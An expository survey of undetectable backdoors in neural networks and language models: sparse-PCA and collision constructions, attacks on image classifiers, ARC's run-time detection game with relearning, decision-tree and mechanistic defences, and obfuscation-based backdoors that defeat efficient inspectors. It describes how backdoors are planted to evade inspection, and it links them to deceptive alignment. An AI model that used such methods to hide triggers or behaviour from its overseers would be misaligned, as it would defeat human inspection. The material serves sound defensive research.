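The developer chooses z first and then draws A from the normal distribution, on the condition that Az is close to zero. This procedure favours each matrix in proportion to the number of sign vectors that the matrix sends close to zero, which slightly changes the distribution of A. If that number were the same for every matrix, backdoored and honest matrices would have exactly the same distribution.

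There are 2^n vectors z with entries +1 and −1. For any one of them, each of the m numbers in Az follows a normal distribution with standard deviation √n. The chance that all m numbers lie within C√n · 2^(−n/m) of zero, for a constant C, is about (0.8C)^m · 2^(−n). Multiplying by 2^n gives the average number of such vectors for an honest matrix, about (0.8C)^m, which is enormous if C is 2 and m is in the hundreds. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies little from one matrix to another. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any test can have, is therefore of order √(m/n) up to logarithmic factors.

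This is statistical undetectability, which holds even against inspectors with unlimited computing power, whereas the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues resist only efficient inspectors. But an advantage of √(m/n) is not negligible, and an inspector can come close to it just by summing the squares of all the entries of A. The condition on Az removes one degree of freedom from each row, so this sum averages about mn − m, compared with mn for an honest matrix. The sum fluctuates by about √(2mn), which usually hides the difference. In the example with colour images, the test has an advantage of about 2 per cent, and an inspector who suspected a supplier of backdooring every model would need to examine roughly a thousand of them.

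An honest network contains the same kind of collisions as a backdoored one, so the model's behavior does not distinguish them. The only difference is that the dishonest developer knows where one of the collisions is. An inspector with unlimited time could search all 2^n sign vectors and find plenty of collisions in either network, but could not tell which vector, if any, the developer had chosen in advance.

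No worst-case guarantee can certify that distant inputs never collide, because every network of this kind has such collisions, even without an attacker. A weaker guarantee, that nobody can find a collision, holds for an honest network and includes the developer, but in a backdoored network the developer alone can find one. The user cannot tell from the weights which kind of network they have, because that depends on how the developer picked the random numbers.

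Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use for the backdoor. A developer could prove that it trained a network by revealing z, and anyone could check the claim by running the network on two inputs. But revealing z, or even one pair of colliding inputs, exposes the backdoor. They therefore propose that developers who want to prove ownership repeatedly use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that someone knows a secret without disclosing it.

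### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not apply to most classifiers. A network that sorts images into ten classes has to compress its data to ten numbers at the end, and a layer that does this cannot be bi-Lipschitz, because it maps some distant points to the same output. The key would still produce collisions in such a network, but outsiders might find other collisions in the later layers, so there would be no proof that the key gives its holder an advantage.

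The developer's control is also narrow. All the collisions lie along a single direction, since x collides with x + z or x plus a small multiple of z. Adding z changes every pixel by one level, which is barely visible, and a good image model should ignore such a change anyway. Adding a large multiple of z makes the image look clearly different, but only by adding a fixed pattern of noise. The key holder cannot make one person's face match another's. It is an open question whether stronger forms of control are possible.

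As a demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers. A simple classifier applied to these lists was about 89 per cent accurate, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models, so networks that meet the constraints can learn something. Adding a scaled-up copy of z to a boot gave a list much closer to the original boot's than another random boot's was. But the first layer compresses 784 numbers to 256. At that ratio, 2^(n/m) is only about 8 while √(nm) is about 450, so the theorem guarantees no strength. The sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of about 16 per cent.

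Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how small an output outsiders could find for a single layer with n = 100. The planted vector gave outputs of length about 10^−10, while the best of three search methods reached 0.03 for m = 10 and 0.13 for m = 30. This suggests a strength of around a billion. However, outputs this small are far below any that an honest matrix of that size would give, so an inspector with unlimited time could recognise the backdoor. They acknowledge this and think it plausible that no efficient inspector could, which would be an ordinary computational guarantee, but they have not proved it. A fourth method, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, recovered the planted vector in small examples when the developer had made Az too close to zero.

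### Practical classifiers and the missing reference

Any proof of undetectability needs a distribution of clean models as its reference. For random Fourier features and for the compressing layer, the training algorithm supplies one, because it draws certain weights from a normal distribution and does not change them. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights, and nobody has a formula for the resulting distribution. The construction based on obfuscation avoids this problem by assuming that honest models contain obfuscated circuits too. In May 2026, two groups tried to extend the sparse PCA backdoor to image classifiers used in practice, and they dealt with the missing reference in different ways.

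Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, modify the last layers of a trained classifier. They add random noise to some of the weights, along with a component in a secret sparse direction, and compute a trigger that pushes the network's internal representation of an image along that direction. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored classifier from the same classifier with only the noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA. As with the earlier ReLU network, the inspector's advantage tends to zero but need not be negligible.

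Eggen and colleagues object that the reference distribution of weights would not occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues answer that if the classifier separates its classes by a wide enough margin, the noise changes none of its predictions, so the noisy version is as clean as the original. A sound detector would have to pass the noisy version, and would then pass the backdoored version almost as often.

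The answer is valid for a detector that must be right about every clean model. But an inspector could refuse any model with unexplained noise in its last layers. This would also exclude the noisy reference models, which are clean, but honest developers don't normally produce such models and would lose nothing. The stronger argument against inspection, that refusing the backdoored models means refusing practically all honest ones, holds only if the reference models are ones that honest developers actually produce. An inspector who has a copy of the original classifier can also subtract its weights to find out that somebody has altered the model, but not whether the alteration is only noise.

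The experiments also fit the theorem poorly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the triggers worked at least 93 per cent of the time on three architectures, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. But the attack lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. If the noise alone changes no predictions, as the margin condition requires, the reference models keep the original accuracy, and an inspector who knows that figure can identify the backdoored models by their lower accuracy. If instead the noise lowers the accuracy, the reference models do not compute the same function as the original, and the argument that they are clean fails. The proof concerns the limit of very wide layers, where this conflict may disappear, but it does not establish that the backdoors in these networks are undetectable.

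Eggen and colleagues use naturally trained models as their reference. Any network that distinguishes two classes must have an internal direction that separates them. Their attack finds such a direction, keeps its largest entries and amplifies it in the weights, so that a suitable trigger pushes an image from one class into the other. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can distinguish the amplified direction from one strengthened by training alone. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which does not exist.

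The conjecture has little to do with the hardness of sparse PCA. That problem is hard because the direction is secret and random, and anyone who knows the direction can measure the variance along it. Eggen and colleagues assume the inspector knows how strong the amplification is and can estimate the direction. The inspector still doesn't know how much variance a clean network would have along that direction, so the obstacle is a lack of data rather than a computational barrier.

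Their results also show why a backdoor's strength needs measuring. Across 16 combinations of model, dataset and classes, the triggers succeeded 85 to 100 per cent of the time on backdoored models and 0 to 96 per cent of the time on the corresponding clean models. In a vision transformer trained on blood cell images, the backdoor raised the trigger's success rate from 0 to 89 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. In another vision transformer, where the trigger made the model mistake cars for trucks, the backdoor raised the rate only from 91 to 95 per cent, so an attacker would have gained little by changing the weights.

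The conjecture applies only to customers who lack the data, computing power or expertise to train clean models of their own. Eggen and colleagues fine-tuned each of their networks for just five epochs, starting from publicly available weights. An inspector with similar data could train a set of clean models of that size and measure how much the variance along the suspect direction normally differs between them.

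## Detecting a trigger when it arrives, and how this depends on learnability

The inspectors discussed so far had to judge a finished model without knowing which input might activate its backdoor. This task is called static detection, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some kinds of network no efficient inspector can succeed at it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore turned to run-time detection in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). Their defender receives a model and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger.

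Having the input can make detection much easier. With a signature backdoor, for example, the public key lets an inspector recognise triggers but not make them. A bank that checked every application before acting on the classifier's answer could avoid the harm without learning whether the classifier had a backdoor. This only works if the attacker cannot change the model afterwards. Christiano and colleagues compare run-time detection to giving the defender one more chance to modify the model after the attacker has finished.

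The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did this work. Its interest in backdoors began with deceptive alignment, but the theorems are about deliberate attackers.

### The game

Christiano and colleagues define success through a game. Both players know a class F of functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1, such as all loan classifiers with a certain architecture. A number ε limits how much of a function's behaviour the attacker may change.

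1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The referee tosses a coin. The defender receives either f with a new random input x, or f* with the trigger x*. In both cases the defender gets the function's full description and can draw more inputs from D.
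5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting wins if the function was f, and rejecting wins if it was f*. The defender also wins if the attacker's f* broke the rules.

The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so only a confidence above 1/2 is useful.

In the bank example, Snoogle has an honest classifier, and a randomly chosen applicant bribes Snoogle. Snoogle alters the classifier so that it reverses its decision on this applicant's form and on almost no others. The bank then receives a form and has to decide whether it is the bribing applicant's. The trigger here is a complete input, whereas in a signature backdoor it is a change that works on any input. Genuine applications practically never contain valid signatures, so a signed application is not a typical draw from D, and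 results about the game do not directly cover it.

### Why the trigger comes between the two functions

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender would be unable to detect it. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the attacker could take two functions that agree on most inputs and pick an input on which they differ as the trigger. Either function could then be the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which.

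A random trigger breaks this symmetry, but only if the referee draws it after the attacker chooses f and before the attacker chooses f*. If the referee drew it after f* was chosen, the two functions would disagree on x* with probability at most ε, so there would usually be no backdoor to detect. If the referee drew it before f was chosen, the attacker could cheat in a less obvious way, which Christiano and colleagues show with indicator functions. The indicator function of a point a outputs 1 on a and 0 on every other input. Let F contain all 2^n of these functions, and let D be uniform over the inputs.

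Suppose the attacker sees x* before choosing the original function. It can choose the indicator function of x* as the original, and the indicator function of another random point b as the backdoored version. In effect, the attacker puts a backdoor into the original and then removes it. The two functions disagree only on x* and b, a fraction 2/2^n of all inputs. Whichever function the coin selects, the defender receives the indicator function of a random point and an unrelated random input, so even unlimited computing time does not help it tell the two cases apart. (The attacker needs a small adjustment for the case where two random points coincide.)

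In the real game, the attacker must commit to f, the indicator function of some point a, before the trigger x* is drawn. The trigger will almost certainly differ from a, so f outputs 0 on it and f* must output 1. Only the indicator function of x* does this. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the input that came with it. This fails only if a random draw hits the point a, which has a probability of about one in a million for 20-bit inputs.

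### How hard a class is to learn

For other classes, the defender's prospects depend on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how varied the functions in a class are. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Rules that approve every loan up to some limit have VC dimension 1. Some of these rules approve a given amount and others refuse it, but none approves the larger of two amounts while refusing the smaller. Rules with both a lower and an upper limit have VC dimension 2. They can label two amounts in all four ways, but with three amounts they cannot approve the smallest and the largest while refusing the one in between. The indicator functions have VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two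 inputs. The class of all functions on n bits has VC dimension 2^n. For neural networks, according to ARC, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

The VC dimension determines how many examples a learner needs. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner receives inputs drawn from D, each labelled with the value of an unknown function f from the class. For every f in the class and every D, it must output a hypothesis that, with high probability, disagrees with f on only a small fraction of inputs from D. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if some learner does this in time polynomial in n, 1/error and 1/(probability of failure).

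One can learn a loan limit by using the largest approved amount among the examples as the estimate. This estimate gives the wrong answer for a new application only if the amount is within the true limit but larger than every approved amount in the examples. After m − 1 examples, the new amount is equally likely to have any rank among the m amounts, so the probability of a mistake is at most 1/m, or one in a thousand with 999 examples.

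Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved a general version of this bound in 1994. For every class of VC dimension d, some method uses m − 1 labelled examples to predict the value of f on a new random input and is wrong with probability at most d/m.

### Relearning and voting

For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

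where d is the VC dimension of the class and Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The method adapts earlier work by Steve Hanneke and others on poisoned training data. The defender has a function f′, which may be f or f*, and an input x′:

1. Draw m − 1 inputs from D and label them by running f′.
2. Use the method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth to predict the label of x′ from these examples, without using f′(x′).
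3. Repeat this r times with new examples.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′).

If f′ is the original function f, most predictions should match it. If f′ is the backdoored function f*, it still agrees with f almost everywhere, so a small sample will probably contain only inputs where they agree. The defender then has only examples of f and is in effect predicting f(x*), which is the opposite of what f* outputs.

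A larger sample size m makes the predictions more accurate, but also makes each sample more likely to include an input that the attacker altered. The proof sets m to about 1/(5ε), so that each sample contains an altered input with probability at most 1/5. Because the samples are independent, voting can almost eliminate the resulting errors. The probability that altered inputs affect a quarter or more of the r votes is at most exp(−r/200), which is below 1 in 20,000 for r = 2,000.

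Voting is less effective against inputs that are hard to predict, because all the votes concern the same x′ and can be wrong together. For an honest function, the probability that more than half of the votes are wrong is at most 2d/m. For a backdoored one, the probability that poor prediction spoils a quarter or more of the votes is at most 4d/m. Since the coin is fair, the defender wins with probability at least about

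1 − 3d/m,

and always more than 1 − 15dε for large enough r.

Suppose d = 1,000 and ε = 10^−6. Then m is about 200,000 and 3d/m is 1.5 per cent, so the confidence is about 98.5 per cent. If ε = 10^−4 instead, m is only about 2,000 and 3d/m is 1.5, so the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing.

Defence may still be possible at ε = 10^−4. To show that no method can do much better in general, Christiano and colleagues describe an attack on d inputs that the class shatters. The attacker gives d − 1 of them probability ε each, puts the remaining probability on the last one, and labels the rare inputs at random. If the referee draws a rare input as the trigger, the attacker reverses only that input's label, which is possible because the class shatters the set. A reversed random label looks like any other random label, so the defender can only guess when it sees a rare input. This limits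 the confidence to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. With d = 1,000, the limit is about 99.95 per cent for ε = 10^−6 and 95 per cent for ε = 10^−4. The theorem does not establish whether a defender can achieve confidence between the guarantees and these limits.

An attacker who wants a backdoor to pass tests will make ε, the fraction of inputs it affects, tiny, and relearning works best when ε is tiny. For example, if a backdoor affects one input in 10^18, 15dε is only 1.5 × 10^−8 even for a class with a VC dimension d of one billion.

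This defender learns how the function behaves on ordinary inputs and checks whether the function's output on x′ matches that behaviour. It needs no labelled triggers, unlike the defender in Kaneko's theorem.

The 98.5 per cent is an average over the coin toss. In the first example, the bound allows false alarms on up to 1 per cent of ordinary inputs and misses on up to 2 per cent of triggers. A bank that receives a million applications a year, nearly all of them ordinary, might have to investigate up to 10,000 false alarms. The actual number could be much lower, because the proof gives only an upper bound.

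The misses may also be spread unevenly across inputs. If the learner always mispredicts certain inputs, an attacker who could choose one of them as the trigger would always win. The guarantee is worst-case over models, since it holds for every function in the class and every distribution, but only average-case over inputs, since it assumes the trigger is drawn at random.

The defence also needs many examples. Reaching 98.5 per cent confidence takes about 200 examples per unit of VC dimension for each vote. If a network has a billion parameters and a VC dimension about as large, that is 200 billion examples per vote. ARC points out that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks, which often learn from far fewer examples than the bounds imply. The defence consists mostly of learning, so it would often need fewer examples too.

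Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence that does not relearn anything. The defender picks a random function h from the class, favouring functions close to f′, and rejects if h and f′ disagree on x′. The probability of picking h is proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m·|h − f′|),

where P is a prior distribution over the class and |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs from D on which h and f′ disagree. Replacing f by f* changes the probability of picking any particular h by a factor of at most exp(2mε). The attacker therefore has little influence over which functions the defender is likely to pick. With a suitable prior and m = 1/ε, the probability of losing is at most of order dε·log(1/(dε)), only a logarithmic factor worse than with relearning.

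This method needs a single draw instead of many rounds of training. A defender might approximate it by adding random noise to the model's weights and comparing the answers, though the proof does not cover this approximation. Christiano and colleagues think methods like this are more promising than relearning for catching real backdoors.

The comparison model can be one that already exists. Speculative decoding speeds up a large language model by having a small draft model propose the next tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that monitors the acceptance rate. If a trigger makes the large model behave abnormally, a clean draft model still proposes the normal tokens, so the rate falls. The signal is strong only if the backdoor changes the output by more than the two models usually differ. A backdoor that changed a single word in a long answer,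 from "refuse" to "approve", might therefore go unnoticed. This method also requires a draft model without the backdoor, whereas relearning requires no trusted model.

### Defenders with limited time

The method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time, so we can infer little from the theorem about what a real defender can do. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, whenever ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), a defender running in time polynomial in n and 1/δ wins with probability at least 1 − δ. The condition on ε is necessary because, if ε is too large, the attack on shattered inputs defeats even defenders with unlimited computation.

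Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender uses the same voting procedure, but makes each prediction by running the efficient learner on the sample and applying the resulting hypothesis to x′. The proof uses just over 920 votes for 99 per cent confidence.

The converse is false, at least in the random oracle model, an idealised setting where everyone can query the same random function. This oracle returns an independent random bit for each new query and the same bit whenever that query is repeated. Each n-bit key K defines a function whose value on x is the oracle's answer to the query (K, x). Learning such a function requires finding its key among 2^n possibilities, because knowing its values on some inputs doesn't otherwise help predict the rest.

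Defence, however, is trivial, because any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs. For small ε, the attacker therefore has no permitted f* to choose, and a defender who always accepts will win.

A class with no room for backdoors is not a very interesting example of defence, so Christiano and colleagues extend the class to allow them. Each function in the extended class may have one exception, and its description openly lists the exceptional input and the output to give there. An attacker can always plant a backdoor by listing x* as the exception, but the defender only has to check whether its input is the listed one. An honest function may also have an exception, but a random input will almost never match it. The functions are still too hard to learn.

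This example is still contrived because the backdoor is openly visible, and it depends on the random oracle. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function, which exists if one-way functions do, could replace the oracle. Their proof does not directly apply to this case, because two keys of a pseudorandom function might produce almost identical functions, and the attacker could then swap one key for the other.

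### Decision trees

Decision trees are a more natural class in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. The size of the tree is the number of leaves. The defender runs the tree on x′, counts the distinct bits tested on the way to the leaf, and rejects x′ if there are too many. This method requires D to be uniform.

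A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2^−k. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the probability of reaching any leaf at depth 30 or more is therefore at most 1,000/2^30, which is less than one in a million. A defender who rejects inputs that reach these leaves will almost never raise a false alarm.

The attacker must send the trigger x* to a deep leaf in at least one of the two trees. Suppose x* reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. Any input that matches x* on all the bits tested along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on that input too. At most a + b bits have to match, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. The rules allow them to disagree on at most a fraction ε, so a + b must be at least log₂(1/ε).

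If ε is below 2^−60, or about 10^−18, then a + b must exceed 60. The trigger is a random input chosen after the original tree, so a is almost certainly below 30. In that case b is above 30, and the defender will reject. The attacker has to test many bits to make an exception this narrow, and the defender can count them along the path to the leaf.

This defence uses no examples and takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that learns polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples, but there is one for learners who can choose their own inputs. A defender who has the tree can choose inputs, so relearning would also work here, though it would generally require running the tree many times.

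The method that takes less computation requires rarer triggers. Its proof needs ε < δ²/s² for a tree with s leaves. For 99 per cent confidence (δ = 0.01) and 1,000 leaves, this means that less than one input in 10^10 can be a trigger, and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more.

The uniform distribution also matters, because under other distributions the number of matching bits can be a poor guide to how many inputs match. On a loan form, one bit might record that the applicant is under 25 and another that the applicant is retired. A quarter of uniformly random bit strings have both bits set, but almost no real forms do. With inputs like these, an attacker may need only a short path to create a rare exception. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar fast methods exist for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even without uniform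 inputs.

### Mechanistic defences

Relearning treats the model as a source of labelled examples, whereas the depth check runs the tree only on x′ and examines how it reaches its answer. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it exploits a function's internal structure in this way. ARC now uses the word for methods that never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Relearning is not mechanistic by that standard, because it infers the answer on x′ from answers on other inputs.

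The depth check has a natural extension to Boolean formulas, which combine input bits through AND, OR and NOT gates, but Thomas Read found a formula that defeats it. In this extension, the defender records which values each gate receives when the formula runs on x′, and raises an alarm if any gate receives a combination that would be very unlikely on a random input.

Write xy for "x and y", and ∨ for "or". The original function is f = xₙxₙ₋₁, which outputs 1 if the last two bits are both 1. The simplest way to add a backdoor is

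x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ ∨ xₙxₙ₋₁.

This version differs from f on a single input, in which every bit is 1 except the last. The check works on it because the part x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ is true on the trigger but is true on a random input with probability only 1/2^(n−1).

Read's formula computes the same function but nests the operations. For n = 4 it is

((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃.

Multiplying this out gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃. The middle term is redundant, because it is true only when the last one is, and removing it leaves the backdoored function. In the nested version, no gate computes the suspicious product on its own. Each step adds another way for the intermediate result to be true, one that requires xₙ to be 1 and is common on random inputs. On the trigger, xₙ is 0, and the result stays true only because x₁, x₂ and all the following bits are 1. Inspecting gates individually does not expose this difference,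 because for any n, every gate receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs.

A slightly better check, which looks at pairs of neighbouring gates, would catch this formula. If an OR gate is true only because of the earlier steps, and the next AND gate is also true, then xₙ must be 0 and all the bits up to that point must be 1, which is very rare after many steps. However, an attacker might be able to spread the evidence over larger groups of gates. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula before checking it, which would also expose this backdoor if the defender can find a suitable rewriting.

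For large neural networks, the same idea is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers hope to understand why a model normally gives good answers, and to flag an answer that looks good for some other reason. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that such detectors separated normal from anomalous behaviour well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They thought the techniques might be useful when little is at stake. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC writes that nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it studies why models perform well.

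Christiano and colleagues ask whether Boolean circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. In such circuits, the longest chain of gates grows in proportion to log n. They can compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, the class to which Read's example belongs. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that these circuits are not efficiently PAC learnable if it is hard to compute cube roots modulo a product of two large primes, a problem closely related to breaking RSA encryption. Under that assumption, an efficient defence would give a natural class that is defendable but not learnable.

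The question appears to be open. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) contains a related result about what someone can learn from labelled examples alone. Adding a trigger that depends on t input bits takes at most 2t + 2 extra gates. For t = 100, this is at most 202 gates, and a circuit with nine or more levels grows by at most one level. If the trigger depends on a constant fraction of all n bits, certifying a circuit of logarithmic depth can take exponentially many examples. This result does not answer the question, because the defender in the game can also read the circuit and has the suspect input. In a circuit built in the obvious way, the extra gates would be easy to find.

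Detection is difficult because an attacker can disguise the circuit. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their proof does not settle whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable, because the obfuscated circuits it uses may be deeper.

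## Why obfuscated programs defeat run-time detection

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves exactly the same but nobody can understand its code. If Snoogle could do this perfectly to a classifier with a signature backdoor, the bank could learn no more from the weights than from queries, which do not reveal the backdoor. Perfect obfuscation is impossible in general, but Christiano and colleagues used a weaker kind, which probably exists, to show that an efficient defender can fail even when given the trigger.

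### From black boxes to indistinguishability

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) calls perfect obfuscation a "virtual black box". Someone who has the obfuscated code can efficiently compute only what they could also efficiently compute by querying the program. The paper proves that no obfuscator achieves this for all programs.

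Two small programs show the idea. The first contains two long secret strings, α and β, and outputs β when given α and zeros otherwise. The second contains the same strings, takes a program as input, and outputs 1 if that program turns α into β. Someone who can only query the two programs will practically never guess α, so they cannot distinguish the first program from one that always outputs zeros. With the code of both, however scrambled, they can tell the difference by running the second program on the first, which gives a 1. Barak and colleagues strengthen this result by constructing a family of programs whose queries do not reveal even one chosen bit of the source code, although anyone can reconstruct all of it from any equivalent program.

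They also proposed weaker goals that their proof does not rule out. One of these, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), requires only that the obfuscated versions of two equally long programs with the same behaviour are computationally indistinguishable. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, compare this to writing a polynomial in standard form. The expressions (x + y)² − (x − y)² and 4xy have the same standard form, so it doesn't reveal which expression was the starting point. For larger expressions, the standard form can be exponentially long. An iO algorithm instead produces a randomised substitute of manageable length that hides the starting point from any efficient algorithm.

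iO does not promise to hide any particular secret. If every program with a certain behaviour gives away a password, the obfuscated program does too. To show that iO hides something, one has to find a second program that behaves identically and does not contain it.

iO alone also provides no security. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find a standard form for any circuit, so iO would exist in a world where all public-key encryption fails. Theorems about obfuscated backdoors therefore assume one-way functions as well.

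The first candidate construction of iO appeared in 2013, and for years afterwards cryptographers kept breaking and repairing the proposals. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), Jain, Lin and Sahai built iO from four established assumptions, which they later reduced to three. The first is that random linear codes are hard to decode when a few entries are corrupted. The second is that a pseudorandom generator can be secure even if each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits. The third concerns certain groups built from elliptic curves, and because of it a quantum computer could break the construction in polynomial time.

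### A function with one value missing

The proof by Christiano and colleagues also needs a puncturable pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key K to compute outputs that look random to anyone without the key. If the function is puncturable, anyone with K can produce a reduced key that works on every input except one, x*. The output on x* still looks random to an efficient observer who has the reduced key.

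For three-bit inputs, the owner applies a length-doubling pseudorandom generator to K and calls the two halves of the output K₀ and K₁. Applying the generator to each half gives K₀₀, K₀₁, K₁₀ and K₁₁, and applying it to each of those gives eight strings, from K₀₀₀ to K₁₁₁. The function's output on 101 is the first bit of K₁₀₁.

To puncture the key at 101, the owner hands out K₀, K₁₁ and K₁₀₀. Anyone can then use K₀ to compute the outputs on the four inputs that begin with 0, K₁₁ for those on 110 and 111, and K₁₀₀ for the one on 100. Only the output on 101 is missing. The generator's output looks random, so the half that the owner reveals at each level doesn't help anyone find the other half. For 128-bit inputs, the punctured key consists of 128 strings and covers all but one of the 2^128 inputs. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali published this tree in 1986, and several groups noticed around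 2013 that its keys can be punctured.

### The proof for circuits

In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker commits to an original function f before seeing the random trigger x*, then chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f on x* and almost nowhere else. Suppose both functions can be any polynomial-size circuits. The attacker makes all n-bit inputs equally likely, picks a random key K, and sets f to an obfuscated circuit for F_K, a puncturable pseudorandom function with a one-bit output.

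Once the referee has drawn x*, the attacker punctures K at x* and writes a circuit that computes

F_K(x), using the punctured key, if x ≠ x*;

1 − F_K(x*), a stored bit, if x = x*.

The obfuscated version of this circuit is f*. It disagrees with f on one input in 2^n, the smallest possible backdoor.

The proof introduces an intermediate circuit f̃, which neither player uses. It is built like f*, except that its stored bit is the correct answer, F_K(x*). The proof then moves from the honest case to the backdoored one in three steps, none of which an efficient defender can notice.

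1. In the honest case, the defender receives f and a random input x. The trigger x* is also random and independent of f, so the pair (f, x*) has the same distribution as (f, x). This step needs no assumption.
2. Replace f by f̃. Both circuits compute F_K on every input, and the attacker can pad the shorter one before obfuscation so that they are equally long. By the definition of iO, the defender cannot tell them apart.
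3. Replace f̃ by f*. Only the stored bit changes. To anyone with just the punctured key and x*, the bit F_K(x*) looks like a coin toss, and so does its opposite. This follows from the existence of one-way functions.

The last step is a reduction. Suppose a defender accepted f̃ 60 per cent of the time and f* only 40 per cent of the time. Someone with the punctured key could toss a coin to choose the stored bit, obfuscate the resulting circuit and give it to the defender. If the defender accepted, the key holder would guess that F_K(x*) equals the stored bit, and otherwise that it equals the opposite bit. This guess would be right 60 per cent of the time, but guessing F_K(x*) from the punctured key with noticeably better than 50 per cent accuracy is supposed to be infeasible.

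Therefore, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, and the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. The attacker needs both obfuscation and puncturing. Without obfuscation, the defender could read the exception in the code, as it can in the class whose functions openly list their exceptions. Puncturing is needed because f and f* behave differently, and iO only conceals differences between programs that behave the same.

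A defender with unlimited time would still win. A class of circuits with million-bit descriptions has a VC dimension of at most a million, so if n = 128, relearning and voting would fail less than once in 10^31 games. The circuit and the trigger contain enough information to expose the backdoor, but no efficient algorithm can extract it.

### An artificial function and a missing key

A bank has no use for a classifier whose answers look random. Relearning still works as a defence whenever an efficient learner can predict the original function, even if that function belongs to an undefendable class. The bank could train its own model on the classifier's answers and refuse the classifier if the model cannot predict its answers on new inputs. This test would reject the circuit in the proof, but it would also reject honest classifiers that are too complicated for the bank to relearn. A bank that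 could relearn every classifier would also have less reason to buy one.

Christiano and colleagues point out that someone with the unpunctured key K could easily detect the trigger by computing F_K(x*) and comparing it with the circuit's answer. An attacker would keep K secret, but a defender who had watched the construction might have seen it. This is one reason for interest in monitoring how models are trained.

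### Obfuscating a trained network

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, applies iO to networks trained for any purpose. The inspector has all the weights and attempts static detection. The honest developer trains a network, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit with iO, and converts the result back into a network. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have a motive to do this, because they could then hand over a model's weights without exposing trade secrets or training data. The dishonest developer follows the same procedure but adds a check to the circuit before obfuscating it.

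The check uses the least significant bits of the input, which have room for a password s and a digital signature on the remaining bits. The circuit contains t = G(s) rather than s itself, where G is a pseudorandom generator that stretches, say, 128 bits to 256. If the low bits hold a valid signature and a string that G maps to t, the circuit gives the answer the developer wants. Otherwise it runs the original classifier.

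iO can hide the check only if some harmless circuit behaves in the same way, and a circuit with a working backdoor has no harmless equivalent. The proof gets around this by replacing t with a truly random 256-bit number. An efficient inspector cannot notice the change, because the outputs of G look random. But G has at most 2^128 outputs, so the chance that any password fits the random number is at most 2^−128. The check then practically never passes on any input, and the circuit computes the same function as the original. iO makes the obfuscated versions of these two circuits indistinguishable, so the backdoored network is indistinguishable from the honest one.

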